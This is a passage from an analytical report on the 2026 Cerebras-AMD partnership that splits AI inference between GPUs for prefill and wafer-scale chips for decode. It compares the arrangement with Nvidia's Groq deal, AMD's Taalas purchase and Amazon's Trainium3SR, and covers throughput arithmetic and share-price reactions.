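Cerebras has to reach its target even though the price it pays for the racks includes AMD's profit. AMD expected a company-wide gross margin of about 56% in the third quarter, according to Dolphin Research's *AMD (Trans)* (2026). If Helios earns a similar margin, more than half of what Cerebras pays for a rack is AMD's gross profit. Cerebras can afford this if its own machines then produce several times as many tokens, but a 20 or 30% gain might not cover AMD's margin.

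Cerebras became profitable by one measure in the third quarter, when it reported an adjusted net profit of $30 million, but its business of selling tokens and machines lost money. Wheatley gives an adjusted operating margin of −14%, which is a loss of about $32 million on core revenue of $230.9 million. The difference was probably interest on the billions of dollars Cerebras raised when it listed on Nasdaq in May.

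### What AMD gets

AMD gains access to the market for fast inference, which Feldman described as closed to GPU makers until they pair their chips with something like a Wafer-Scale Engine. A customer who wants a thousand tokens per second would otherwise have no reason to buy from AMD. With the joint product, AMD can sell that customer the prefill hardware without waiting for a fast decode chip of its own, although it has bought Taalas, a start-up that makes inference hardware.

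The partnership may also make AMD's older GPUs more useful. Feldman said a previous-generation GPU used for prefill alongside a CS system would far outperform the same GPU working alone. Owners of Instinct GPUs could then keep them longer, which is a selling point for AMD but also a reason to delay buying Helios.

The direct sales are likely to be small for AMD. If Cerebras used the split at every site it had under contract in November and gave a fifth of the power to Helios, it would need about 140 megawatts of racks, or roughly 570 of them. That is 7% of the 2 gigawatts that Anthropic may deploy, and AMD also has Helios commitments from OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Dolphin Research reports that AMD expected revenue of about $13 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, AMD takes in about $1 billion a week, slightly more than Cerebras expects in core revenue for all of 2026.

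This imbalance is a risk for Cerebras. If Helios racks or their memory run short, AMD has a strong reason to supply its largest customers first. A delay that hardly affected AMD's results could leave Cerebras running prefill on its own wafers at sites where it had planned to use GPUs.

AMD also bought shares in Cerebras in the funding round that closed in February. Its law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026), confirms that it represented AMD in that round. The round sold about 4.3% of the company to at least nine investors, so AMD must have bought less than that. Cerebras had no preferred shares left after its stock-market listing, so AMD's will have become ordinary shares, and AMD may have sold some of them since. The stake is too small to matter much to a company of AMD's size.

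AMD has also promised to invest in a much larger customer. Barchart's *CBRS Stock Alert* (2026) reports that AMD announced an investment of up to $5 billion in Anthropic at the same July event. When a supplier funds its customers, its sales to them are weaker evidence of independent demand. This applies far more to Anthropic's order than to Cerebras's, since Cerebras had $8.6 billion in cash and investments at the end of June and could buy racks without AMD's money.

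AMD's main risk is that other companies' chips could easily replace its GPUs in the joint service. Cerebras already works with Amazon's chips. It had not tried Nvidia's GPUs by the August call, but on 1 December it announced a similar pairing with Nvidia. The service's speed comes from Cerebras's wafers, so customers who choose it for speed may not care whose GPUs process their prompts.

### Would faster wafers make a partner unnecessary?

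Cerebras expects to raise its throughput more than twentyfold by the end of 2027, and Komin said it would also quadruple its speed by then. On the August call, Quinn Bolton of Needham asked whether these gains would remove the need to split inference between different chips or just make the combination faster.

Feldman didn't choose between the two, but he called the question central to Cerebras's planning. He said that twenty times the throughput at the same cost would put Cerebras in a great position. He added that Cerebras's own systems were improving and that the company was looking for ways to raise the split system's throughput through inventions and further partnerships.

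The target may already depend on a partner. The CS-4 doubles the speed of each wafer, and 网易 reports that the CS-5, due to enter production in early summer 2027, should double the CS-4's performance. Two doublings give a factor of four, which matches Komin's figure for speed. Multiplying by the claimed fivefold gain from disaggregation gives twenty:

2 × 2 × 5 = 20

Cerebras hasn't published a breakdown, so this could be a coincidence. The answer also depends on what Cerebras counts. A CS-4 rack has three wafers and a CS-3 has one, so the two hardware generations could give a twelvefold gain per system without any GPUs. Software improvements might account for the rest.

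Even if wafers alone became twenty times as productive, GPUs could still be worth adding. A wafer that runs twice as fast does both prefill and decode in half the time, so prefill still takes up the same share of its running time. Moving prefill to GPUs saves power as long as they do much more arithmetic per watt than the wafer, as Helios does with 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. The CS-4 narrows that lead by at most 30%, and AMD's next GPUs will presumably widen it again.

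More memory on the wafer would also weaken the case for GPUs, because prompts being processed would no longer take up memory needed to generate answers. Cerebras plans to stack memory on its wafers, but not before the CS-6. Until then, the answer to Bolton's question is fairly clear, though Feldman could have given it more directly. Cerebras will probably still benefit from other companies' prefill chips on workloads with long new prompts, but it has less need for AMD in particular.

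### Share prices and analysts

Cerebras's shares rose by nearly 5% on 23 July, to more than $220, according to TechNews' *Cerebras AI 晶片導入 AMD Helios 機櫃 股價揚近 5%* (2026), which cites CNBC. Other reports gave a rise of 11% during the day, which would have taken the shares from about $210 to about $233 before they fell back. The smaller figure is probably the rise at the close, because TechNews published its report several hours after trading ended in New York and Barchart's figures also imply a price a little above $220.

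The shares moved much more after Cerebras's quarterly results.

| Date in 2026 | News | Change in Cerebras's share price |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Partnership with AMD | Up nearly 5% on the day |
| 12 August | Second-quarter results | Down as much as 17% after hours |
| 12 November | Third-quarter results and Microsoft deal | Up 17 to 18% after hours |

Feldman spent a good part of the August call on the benefits of disaggregation, but the shares still fell. The main concern was hardware revenue, which had dropped 23% from a year earlier under standard accounting, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (2026). Even after November's rise, the shares were about 47% below their level at the May listing, according to the CNBC report that EconoTimes relays. Investors seem to have welcomed the AMD deal but cared much more about whether Cerebras can deliver what it has already sold.

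Barchart reported that Wall Street analysts' consensus rating in July was "Strong Buy", with a mean price target of $280, more than 25% above the price at the time. Barchart writer Wajeeh Khan argued that AMD's racks fill a major gap in what Cerebras can offer, and that the deal makes Cerebras less reliant on a few large customers such as OpenAI. The first point is sound, but the second is weaker because AMD is a supplier here and brings no revenue itself. The deal diversifies Cerebras's business only if cheaper tokens attract new customers.

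Analysts from Barclays, TD Cowen and Needham were more cautious. On the August call, they asked Feldman who would earn money from the deal and when, but did not challenge the fivefold figure.

Engineers had raised doubts about the economics before the deal. In May, Xie and colleagues published measurements showing how quickly GPUs are improving at higher speeds. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack system had 20 times the throughput of the older H100 at 40 tokens per second per user, and 100 times at 120 tokens per second. GPUs are still far from the 800 or more tokens per second at which Feldman says they can't compete at all. But price-sensitive customers may be content with a few hundred tokens per second, and if GPUs keep improving at this rate, Cerebras will find it harder to win them, even with AMD's help.

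## How does the partnership compare with Nvidia's $20 billion Groq deal?

On 24 December 2025, seven months before AMD and Cerebras announced their plan, Nvidia made a deal with the start-up Groq for access to a fast decode chip. Groq's language processing unit (LPU) keeps a model's weights in SRAM, as Cerebras's wafer does. The press usually gives the deal's price as $20 billion, but Nvidia's accounts show $17 billion.

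### What Nvidia obtained

Groq described the deal as a non-exclusive licence to its inference technology. Groq's founder Jonathan Ross, president Sunny Madra, and other staff moved to Nvidia. Groq remained an independent company under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and kept its cloud service running. Groq's statement did not include a price, but Alex Davis, the head of an investment firm that had backed Groq, gave CNBC the $20 billion figure, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia to license technology from inference chip startup Groq* (2025). That would be nearly three times Groq's valuation of $6.9 billion three months earlier.

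NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* lists $13 billion paid at closing and $4 billion due within a year. In return, Nvidia received no shares in Groq, existing products or customer contracts. It valued the technology at $2.5 billion and recorded $14.4 billion, about 85% of the price, as goodwill, which it attributes mainly to the workforce and the future development of the technology. By 26 July 2026 it had paid $2.9 billion of the $4 billion due, according to its half-year accounts (NVIDIA, 2026), leaving about $1.1 billion. The other $3 billion in Davis's figure may be pay promised to the staff who moved, which accountants treat as wages rather than part of the price, but this is a guess.

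Nvidia legally licensed Groq's technology rather than acquiring the company, so StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Everything We Know* (2026) is wrong to report that Nvidia "acquired Groq". In practice, though, the deal is close to an acquisition. SiliconANGLE notes that companies use such deals to get a start-up's people and technology without the antitrust scrutiny that an acquisition often brings. Because the licence is non-exclusive, Groq could also license the design to AMD, but AMD would get it without most of the people who know how to improve it.

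### The Groq 3 LPX rack

Nvidia unveiled its first product from the deal, the Groq 3 LPX, in March 2026. It is a rack of 256 LPUs that works alongside the Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. Nvidia had earlier planned the Rubin CPX, a specialised chip for the opposite stage, prefill, which would have left decode to ordinary GPUs. Nvidia cancelled that chip, as Tom's Hardware points out.

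Each LPU has only 500 MB of SRAM, while a Rubin GPU has about 288 GB of HBM. But the LPU reads its memory at 150 terabytes per second, about seven times as fast as the GPU. According to NVIDIA, an LPX rack has 128 GB of SRAM with a total bandwidth of 40 petabytes per second, plus 12 TB of ordinary memory. A Cerebras CS-4 rack has slightly more SRAM, at 132 GB, but more than three times the bandwidth.

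The CS-4 keeps its SRAM on three wafers, while the LPX spreads it over 256 chips, so delays between the LPX's chips could cancel out the benefit of fast memory. To limit these delays, Groq plans every transfer before the model runs. A compiler, which turns the model into instructions for the chips, sets the clock cycle on which each chip sends each piece of data and the cycle on which the next chip uses it. The chips don't have to request data or compete for a link. They send results in 320-byte pieces as soon as each is ready, so they can calculate and communicate at the same time.

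NVIDIA argues that this lets thousands of LPUs work as a single processor. It criticises designs that concentrate memory and arithmetic on one large chip, saying they only postpone the networking problem until a model outgrows the chip. That description fits Cerebras, though NVIDIA doesn't name it. Cerebras's advantage is that a model needs far fewer wafers than LPUs. At half a byte per weight, Kimi K2.6 fills at least 12 wafers or 1,000 LPUs, which is four LPX racks. It needs eight racks if the LPUs store its weights in 8 bits.

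The precise timetable applies only inside the LPX system, because GPUs don't run to a fixed schedule. Nvidia therefore places an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, between the LPUs and the GPUs to absorb differences in timing, according to *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026), ServeTheHome's report on a Hot Chips conference talk. Data travels between the racks over Nvidia's Spectrum-X Ethernet, according to *Nvidia Inference* (2026).

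### How Nvidia divides the work

In the arrangement that Nvidia promotes most for very large models, its GPUs do all of prefill and part of every decode step. Decode can be split this way because each layer of a language model has two main parts. The attention part relates the current token to earlier ones, so it must read the user's KV cache. The feed-forward part, which in a model like Kimi consists mostly of the experts, works on each token separately and needs only the weights.

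Batching helps the feed-forward part much more than attention, because users can share weights but not caches. Nvidia leaves attention on the GPUs, whose HBM has room for many caches, and puts the feed-forward weights in the LPUs' SRAM. To generate one token, the machines repeat the following steps for each layer:

1. The GPUs run attention, reading the user's cache from HBM.
2. They send the result, a list of a few thousand numbers, to the LPUs.
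3. The LPUs run the feed-forward part and send their result back.
4. The GPUs begin the next layer.

NVIDIA lists two other ways to use the racks. In one, the GPUs do prefill and the LPX does all of decode, which is the split AMD and Cerebras have chosen. In the other, called speculative decoding, a small "draft" model on the LPX predicts the next few tokens and the large model on the GPUs checks them together. If the predictions are right, the large model produces several tokens in one pass.

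The table compares the traffic for a 100,000-token prompt to Kimi K2.6, assuming that every layer uses full attention and each number takes up two bytes.

| Arrangement | GPUs | SRAM machine | What crosses the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD and Cerebras | Prefill | All of decode | 7 GB of cache, once |
| Nvidia, prefill and decode split | Prefill | All of decode | 7 GB of cache, once |
| Nvidia, attention split off | Prefill and attention | Feed-forward part | 1.75 MB per output token, in 122 transfers |
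| Nvidia, speculative decoding | The whole large model | A small draft model | A few bytes per draft token |

### Many small transfers or one large one

The figure of 1.75 MB comes from the 7,168 numbers that Kimi passes from layer to layer. They take up about 14 KB, and they cross the link twice in each of 61 layers:

7,168 × 2 bytes × 2 directions × 61 layers = 1.75 MB

If the GPUs send a separate copy to each of the eight experts a token uses, the total could be up to eight times larger.

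Even so, Nvidia's arrangement can send less data overall. For a coding agent's typical answer of 214 tokens, it sends about 374 MB, while Helios sends a 7 GB cache. The two systems send the same amount when the answer is about 4,000 tokens long. On the agent's next call, Helios sends only about 61 MB if the wafers have kept the earlier cache, which is less than Nvidia's system would send. If the wafers have deleted it, Helios has to send the whole cache again, while Nvidia's GPUs still hold theirs.

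Delay is a bigger problem for Nvidia than bandwidth, because each step can't begin until the data from the previous one arrives. At 1,000 tokens per second, one user's traffic would take up less than 2% of a 400-gigabit link in each direction. But each token would have only one millisecond for all 122 transfers and the calculation, which leaves less than about 8 microseconds per transfer. A hop between two CS-3s takes 5 microseconds, and a token on 13 wafers makes only 13 of them. If each of Nvidia's 122 transfers took that long, the transfers alone would limit a user to about 1,600 tokens per second.

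Nvidia keeps both kinds of chip busy by dividing users into small batches. While the GPUs run attention for one batch, the LPUs run the feed-forward part for another. This raises total output but doesn't shorten any one user's wait. Speculative decoding could shorten it, because one round of transfers could then serve several tokens.

Keeping the cache in HBM also slows token generation. A Rubin GPU takes about 0.32 milliseconds to read a 7 GB cache, nearly a third of the time available for each token at 1,000 tokens per second. At full bandwidth, the wafers would take about 0.3 microseconds. Nvidia can spread one user's cache over several GPUs to read it faster, but the GPUs then have to coordinate.

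In return, Nvidia's system can serve many more long conversations at once. A Vera Rubin rack has 20.7 TB of HBM, which can hold more than 2,900 caches of this size if the weights are stored elsewhere, while sixteen CS-3 wafers have room for about 21.

### Nvidia's speed claims

The best evidence for the LPX's speed is a test by Artificial Analysis, which ran Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, on an LPX system in one of Nvidia's data centres. The median speed was 3,431 tokens per second with 100,000 tokens of context and 3,382 with 10,000. Nvidia measured a median of 4,767 tokens per second on a separate set of coding questions.

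Nvidia describes the result as four times faster than the nearest alternative, which it doesn't name. ServeTheHome thinks it was a Cerebras CS-3. If so, the CS-3 ran at about 860 tokens per second, and a CS-4 running twice as fast would still be half as fast as the LPX. The comparison may be uneven. ServeTheHome describes the rival as the closest public competitor, so Artificial Analysis may have tested a service that paying customers were also using, while Nvidia could keep the system it set up free of other work.

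The test also provides little evidence about Nvidia's plan for very large models. Gemma's 31 billion weights take 62 GB at two bytes each, so the whole model fits in one LPX rack with room for a cache. Nvidia attributes the steady speed at long context to fast SRAM access across the rack, which suggests that the LPUs did all of the decoding. A trillion-weight model with attention running on GPUs would face the transfer delays described above.

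Nvidia has published only projections for such models. It says LPX and Vera Rubin together will produce up to 35 times more tokens per megawatt than its GB200 NVL72 rack. That figure is for models with at least a trillion weights, 400,000 tokens of context and 400 tokens per second for each user. The baseline makes the gain look large for two reasons. The GB200 belongs to the previous generation, so part of the gain comes from the newer GPUs rather than Groq's chips. And 400 tokens per second is about twice the theoretical maximum that Xie and colleagues give for that generation on frontier models.

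ServeTheHome reports a more useful comparison from Nvidia's talk, between Vera Rubin with LPUs and Vera Rubin alone. Adding LPUs raises the top speed per user up to fivefold, but total output per watt falls as they take over more of the work. AMD and Cerebras's fivefold claim is about tokens per watt, so the two figures measure different things.

Nvidia announced on 24 August 2026 that the LPX was in full production and named Nebius as the first AI cloud company to adopt it. Groq also plans to install LPX racks in its own cloud, with help from Dell. ServeTheHome writes that Nvidia buys the chips from Groq and is still developing its own LPUs, so Groq may be both a supplier to Nvidia and a customer for the finished racks. Neither Nebius's nor Groq's plans included a date for customer access. Jon Peddie Research's *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference* argues that the larger test will be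 the cost of real deployments, the range of models they support and how fully operators can use the hardware.

### Did AMD get what Nvidia paid for?

A July TechRadar headline presented the partnership as AMD's way to get the SRAM-based decoding that Nvidia had bought for $20 billion.

| | AMD and Cerebras | Nvidia and Groq |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Separate companies; AMD bought a small stake in Cerebras in February 2026 | Nvidia has a licence and much of Groq's staff; Groq remains independent |
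| Known cost | Cerebras buys racks from AMD at an undisclosed price | Nvidia pays $17 billion |
| Control of the decode roadmap | Cerebras | Nvidia |
| Software | Cerebras's router and KV Portal, with open-source engines on the GPUs | Nvidia's Dynamo directs both racks, and its CUDA platform supports both chips |
| SRAM per decode unit | 44 GB per wafer, 132 GB per CS-4 rack | 0.5 GB per chip, 128 GB per LPX rack |
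| Division of work | GPUs do prefill, wafers do decode | Three options, including attention on the GPUs |
| Sales channel | Cerebras Cloud first | Racks for cloud companies |
| Status | In production with Instinct GPUs and CS-3s by November 2026 | Racks in full production since August 2026 |

As TechRadar says, both arrangements add an SRAM machine for decode, but AMD did not get most of what Nvidia paid for. Nvidia has the engineers, decides what they build next and can sell a customer both the prefill and decode racks. AMD sells only the prefill machine and has no say in the design of the next wafer, and Cerebras sets the price of the combined service. Cerebras also announced a pairing with Nvidia's GPUs on 1 December, so Nvidia can offer its customers access to wafer-scale decode through Cerebras as well as its own LPUs.

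But AMD spent far less, with good reason. The $17 billion equals about seven weeks of Nvidia's net profit in the year to January 2026, while AMD expected only about $13 billion of revenue in the third quarter. Buying Cerebras would have cost even more than the Groq deal, since investors had valued the company at about $23 billion in February. Cerebras also bears most of the risk that customers stop paying extra for fast tokens.

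Partnering was also quick. Cerebras had a version with Instinct GPUs in production less than four months after the July announcement, while Nvidia took eight months to bring the LPX to full production, even though Groq already had a working chip. The timelines aren't directly comparable, because Cerebras had to connect machines in its own cloud, while Nvidia had to manufacture a rack that other companies could buy and run. Nvidia's customers also get hardware and software from one supplier, which should make faults easier to trace than in a system from two suppliers.

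### AMD's purchase of Taalas

On 6 August 2026, two weeks after the Cerebras announcement, AMD (2026) agreed to buy Taalas, a Toronto start-up that makes inference chips. AMD didn't disclose the price, and the purchase still needed regulatory approval.

Taalas builds a model's weights into the chip during manufacture, whereas a GPU or a wafer can load a new model at any time. The Taalas chip therefore never has to fetch weights from a separate memory. According to Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026), Taalas claims that a single transistor can store a 4-bit weight and perform its multiplication. Its first chip, the HC1, contains all of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Taalas says the chip generates about 17,000 tokens per second for one user and draws about 200 watts.

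Taalas also says this is 73 times the speed of Nvidia's H200 GPU at a tenth of the power, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). That implies about 233 tokens per second for the H200, which looks like the speed for a single user. A GPU serving a large batch produces far more tokens per second in total, so the ratio probably overstates the advantage for an operator with many customers.

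The HC1 can run only the model it was made for. Taalas reduces the cost of switching by changing just two of the chip's 100 or so layers for each new model, and it says a new version takes about two months. Model size is a harder problem, because the second chip, the HC2, is for models of about 20 billion weights, and Kimi K2.6 would need about 50 of them. An operator would have to replace all 50 to move to a new version, and Kimi K2.6 already has a successor with about three times as many weights.

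AMD plans to add Taalas's technology to its range of AI chips and to develop systems that combine it with Instinct GPUs. Futurum doubts AMD will continue the HC1 line in its current form. It thinks AMD mainly wanted the two-month design process and a team whose founders once worked at AMD. It sees room for both deals, with Cerebras serving customers who need the lowest latency and Taalas serving heavily used models that rarely change.

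The press, rather than AMD, has described the Cerebras partnership and the Taalas purchase as responses to Nvidia. TechRadar's headline compared the partnership with the Groq deal, and SiliconANGLE and Futurum did the same with the Taalas purchase. AMD's announcement of the Taalas purchase doesn't mention Nvidia, and the performance estimate in the July release compares the joint system only with Cerebras's wafers. The press's description is still reasonable, since AMD competes with Nvidia for the same customers and openly compares Helios with Vera Rubin.

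On Cerebras's August call, Andrew Feldman doubted that data-centre inference would be the first use of Taalas's technology. The small size of the models Taalas can handle supports his doubt. But AMD named Helios and Instinct, both data-centre products, in its announcement, and 200 watts is too much for a phone or a thin laptop.

A small, fixed model could be useful in a data centre before Taalas can handle a trillion weights. It could be the draft model in speculative decoding while Instinct GPUs run the large model, much as the LPX runs the draft model in one of Nvidia's arrangements. Only the draft tokens would have to cross the link. AMD hasn't announced such a product, and an operator might need new chips whenever the large model changed enough to make the draft model's guesses unreliable.

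## Who else splits inference between different chips, and what is the case against it?

Amazon agreed to split inference with Cerebras four months before AMD did. On 13 March 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, announced that it would install CS-3 systems in its data centres and connect them to servers built around Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. The Trainium chips will do prefill and the CS-3s will do decode. The KV cache will travel between them over Elastic Fabric Adapter, Amazon's data-centre network.

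### Amazon's service with Cerebras

Amazon originally planned to launch the service within a couple of months and to sell it only through Bedrock. By June, Cerebras was telling investors that the service would affect its results mainly in 2027, which Converge Digest took as a sign that the companies were still developing and preparing the system. In August, Cerebras said the service would launch in the first quarter of 2027, at least seven months later than originally planned.

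Cerebras announced the AMD version after the Amazon one but had it in production by November. It could install AMD's GPUs in a cloud it already ran, while the CS-3s at Amazon must work with Nitro, the system that keeps AWS customers' data separate. That may explain part of the delay at Amazon.

The agreement with Amazon runs for several years, but the companies did not disclose its financial terms, according to IEEE ComSoc's *AWS to deploy AI inference chips from Cerebras in its data centers*. When Joshua Buchalter of TD Cowen asked about them in August, Andrew Feldman gave no figures or payment terms, according to Zhitong Finance's transcript. Cerebras names AWS among the few large customers it depends on, which suggests that Amazon will pay Cerebras for machines or capacity. But Cerebras's $25.4 billion backlog at the end of June included nothing from AWS, so Amazon had probably not committed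 to a minimum purchase by then.

Cerebras has opposite roles in the two deals. With AMD, it buys the prefill racks, runs both machines and sells the service. With Amazon, it supplies the decode machines, while Amazon owns the Trainium servers, runs the data centre and deals with the customers. Cerebras gets access to Amazon's customers without having to find space or power for the machines. In exchange, Amazon controls the price of the service and can later replace the wafers.

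### Nvidia's pairing with Cerebras

Nvidia became Cerebras's third prefill partner on 1 December 2026. The first version combines CS-3s with GB300 NVL72 racks, the generation before Vera Rubin. Nvidia expects it to be available in Cerebras Cloud by the end of the year and says deployments in customers' own data centres have begun. The companies plan to use Vera Rubin racks with the CS-4 and CS-5 in 2027.

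They are also exploring NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies' chips use Nvidia's fast connections inside a rack. A faster link could make finer splits practical, such as running attention on the GPUs and the experts on the wafers.

| | Amazon and Cerebras | AMD and Cerebras | Nvidia and Cerebras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill machine | Trainium3 servers | Helios racks in the July plan, Instinct GPUs in production | GB300 NVL72 racks |
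| Decode machine | CS-3 | CS-3 | CS-3 |
| Location | Amazon's data centres | Cerebras's data centres first | Cerebras's and customers' data centres |
| Who sells the service | Amazon, through Bedrock | Cerebras, through its cloud | Cerebras, and operators who install the system |
| Status in early December 2026 | Expected in the first quarter of 2027 | In production | Due in Cerebras Cloud by the end of 2026 |

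Talpade lists AWS, Fireworks AI, Gimlet Labs and General Compute as partners with early access to Cerebras's split system for their own deployments.

### Amazon's own decode chip

Amazon announced a possible replacement for Cerebras's wafers on the same day as the Nvidia deal. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) describes a system in which Trainium3 does prefill and a new SRAM chip does decode. The planned Cerebras service splits the work the same way.

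Amazon demonstrated the system with Ergo, an open model it released that day. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, of which 55 billion are active for each token, according to *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026). It is slightly larger than Kimi K2.6 and uses about 70% more weights per token. Dotson reports that Ergo generates 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 with the SRAM chip.

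Cerebras's wafers reached 981 tokens per second on Kimi K2.6, but this is not directly comparable with Amazon's figure, because Artificial Analysis measured Cerebras's speed independently, while Amazon's is a peak speed on a system in limited preview. Ergo's design also helps with long prompts. In three of every four layers, attention covers only a fixed length of recent text, so the cache for those layers stops growing at that length. This leaves more SRAM for other users and less data to transfer.

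Amazon has a financial reason to prefer its own chip, because it wouldn't have to pay Cerebras's profit margin. There is no sign yet that it has dropped Cerebras, which still counted AWS as an early-access partner two weeks before the announcement. Amazon may offer both, as it already rents out Nvidia's GPUs alongside Trainium. But if Trainium3SR runs other large models as fast as Ergo, Cerebras will need to offer a lower price or even higher speed to stay in Amazon's data centres.

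### Larger groups of one kind of chip

An operator that uses one kind of chip needs only one set of software and avoids the fixed hardware ratio and cache conversion of a mixed system. The main drawback is lower speed, but chip makers are increasing the speed by linking more chips together.

Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025) describes systems of up to 144 linked chips. Large groups are particularly useful for models with many experts, because more users can share each reading of an expert's weights. Suppose 1,000 users each need one token, and each token uses eight of a layer's 256 experts, as in Ergo. If one group of chips serves all the users, each expert processes about 31 tokens per reading:

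1,000 × 8 ÷ 256 = 31

If nine smaller groups each hold a copy of the model and serve a ninth of the users, each expert processes only about 3.5 tokens per reading. Together, the smaller groups have to read nearly nine times as much data to produce the same output.

AWS says that in real use Trainium3 systems produce more than five times as many output tokens per megawatt as Trainium2 systems, at a similar delay for each user. Cerebras claims a gain of the same size from adding GPUs to its wafers, but AWS's gain comes from replacing one generation of chip with the next. The two gains have different baselines, and an operator could benefit from both by using newer chips for prefill.

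Independent evidence also suggests that using one kind of chip can be economical. Xie and colleagues report that Trainium3 gives better performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 on InferenceX, an inference benchmark. This supports using Trainium alone instead of GPUs alone, but it doesn't show whether either is cheaper than a split system at a thousand tokens per second.

Many customers may not need that much speed. The median coding agent in Zhu and colleagues' records produced 214 tokens per call, and Claude's median speed was about 47 tokens per second, including the wait for the first token. The table shows how long an answer would take at that speed and at Ergo's two speeds, ignoring any further wait for the first token.

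| Speed | 214-token answer | 10,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 47 tokens per second | 4.6 seconds | 213 seconds |
| 400 tokens per second | 0.54 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 2,200 tokens per second | 0.10 seconds | 4.5 seconds |

Going from 47 to 400 tokens per second accounts for about 90% of the total time saved. The SRAM chip saves only another 0.4 seconds on a short answer, which a developer would hardly notice on a single call, but it saves another 20 seconds when a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

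### Speculative decoding

Operators can also speed up decode with speculative decoding, which doesn't require a second kind of chip. A draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects, then adds one token of its own.

If the draft model proposes k tokens and the large model accepts each with probability a, the average number of tokens per pass is

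(1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

With four guesses and an 80% chance of accepting each, each pass of the large model produces about 3.4 tokens on average. If each guess takes 5% as long as that pass, the user receives tokens about 2.8 times as fast as without the draft model.

This assumes that checking five tokens takes no longer than generating one. In a model like Kimi, the five tokens may need different experts. If the model chose experts independently for each token, it would read about 38 experts per layer for a single user instead of eight. That would cancel the gain if memory bandwidth were the limit. But Shan and colleagues found that GPUs serving one user lose much of their time starting and synchronising small programs, so producing several tokens per pass can still help.

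With 64 users, the extra reading is much smaller. Their tokens already use about 74% of the experts in each layer, and checking four guesses per user raises this to nearly 100%. The arithmetic still rises fivefold, and the work on rejected guesses is wasted. Speculative decoding is therefore least useful with very large batches, which already keep the arithmetic units busy.

Talpade ranks several methods by generation speed, placing GPU prefill with Cerebras decode above both speculative decoding and splitting attention from the experts. The ranking mostly reflects the speed of the wafer, not the split. Speculative decoding also works with a split system, so an operator can use both.

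### Wafers without GPUs

Cerebras was selling very fast inference before it added other companies' chips. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model that runs on Cerebras systems at more than 1,000 tokens per second, according to Sacra. Meta uses Cerebras to serve its Llama 4 models up to 18 times as fast as GPU-based alternatives. Amazon plans to offer its own Nova models and some open models on Cerebras hardware, and Cerebras said in March that AWS would support both systems that split inference between chips and systems that don't.

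GPUs matter mainly to the operator, who may be able to serve more users from the same power supply. Cerebras has published one production measurement that supports this. Talpade reports that throughput per megawatt rose fivefold on 14 November when Cerebras moved prefill for GPT-OSS-120B to AMD GPUs, compared with using CS-3s alone. This shows that the split can raise throughput per megawatt with real customers' traffic, but not what would happen with a trillion-weight model, because GPT-OSS-120B is small enough to fit on two wafers.

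### Which customers should use a split system?

The best choice depends mainly on how much new text the model has to read and whether someone is waiting for the answer.

| Workload | Probable best choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that work overnight | GPUs or Trainium alone | Nobody is waiting, so large batches can keep the cost low |
| Chat and short coding steps | GPUs or Trainium alone | A few hundred tokens per second removes most of the wait |
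| Long reasoning from a short prompt | An SRAM machine alone | There is little prefill to move elsewhere |
| Fast coding agents that reuse their caches | An SRAM machine alone | Most of the prompt is already in the cache |
| Fast answers about long, new documents | A split system | Both prefill and decode are substantial |
| Small or unpredictable traffic | One kind of chip | The operator can't keep two kinds of machine equally busy |

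Live security checks could also suit a split system. Cerebras is working with the security company CrowdStrike on a service in which a language model inspects a business's network traffic as it passes. The model has to process new text constantly, and any delay slows the traffic. But if it outputs only a one-word verdict, fast decode has little value and GPUs alone may be enough.

These recommendations apply to whoever runs the machines. A small company can still use a split system by renting it from a large cloud provider, which combines many customers' requests and can keep both kinds of chip busy. That favours Cerebras Cloud and Bedrock over customers' own data centres, unless a customer has very large and steady traffic.

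### What changes in a market that Nvidia leads?

In March, *AWS Rises to the Agentic AI Moment With Cerebras Integration* (Burke, 2026) called Amazon's deal a significant departure from inference built around GPUs. By December, Nvidia had adapted and could sell GPUs alone, with its own Groq-based racks, or for use with Cerebras's wafers. The partnership therefore gives AMD a way into the market for very fast inference without shutting Nvidia out.

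Investors reacted more strongly to Nvidia's deal than to AMD's. TechNews reported that Cerebras's shares rose by nearly 5% on 23 July, the day of the AMD announcement. The News International reports that they rose by about 18 to 21% before the market opened on 1 December. Dotson's article on Trainium3SR appeared a few hours after that premarket rise, which therefore may not reflect Amazon's competing chip.

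AMD may face more competition to supply prefill chips, even inside Cerebras's data centres. Xie and colleagues report that Amazon plans to sell Trainium chips to other companies in 2027. In August, Feldman told analysts that he was interested in installing Trainium and CS systems together outside Amazon's data centres. Cerebras could then choose among AMD, Nvidia and Amazon for each new site, which would help it negotiate a lower price for prefill hardware.

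Cerebras faces a similar threat in decode, because all three of its prefill partners have their own decode technology or are acquiring it. Nvidia has the Groq 3 LPX, Amazon has Trainium3SR, and AMD has agreed to buy Taalas. AMD is the furthest from replacing Cerebras, since Taalas's next chip is for models with only about 20 billion weights. For now, AMD needs Cerebras in order to offer very fast inference on the largest models, while Nvidia and Amazon have alternatives.

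## How far has the joint service got?

By early December 2026, customers could use a limited version of the joint service, with only one model known to be running on it. Since mid-November, Cerebras has used AMD Instinct GPUs to process prompts for GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open model, while CS-3s generate the answers. In July, the companies had described a more ambitious product that would use Helios racks to process prompts. They based their performance estimate for it on Kimi K2.6, which has about eight times as many weights as GPT-OSS-120B.

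### From plan to production

The companies use "production" to mean either that factories are making a machine, as AMD said of Helios in August, or that an online service is handling real customers' requests.

| Date in 2026 | What the companies said | Stage |
|---|---|---|
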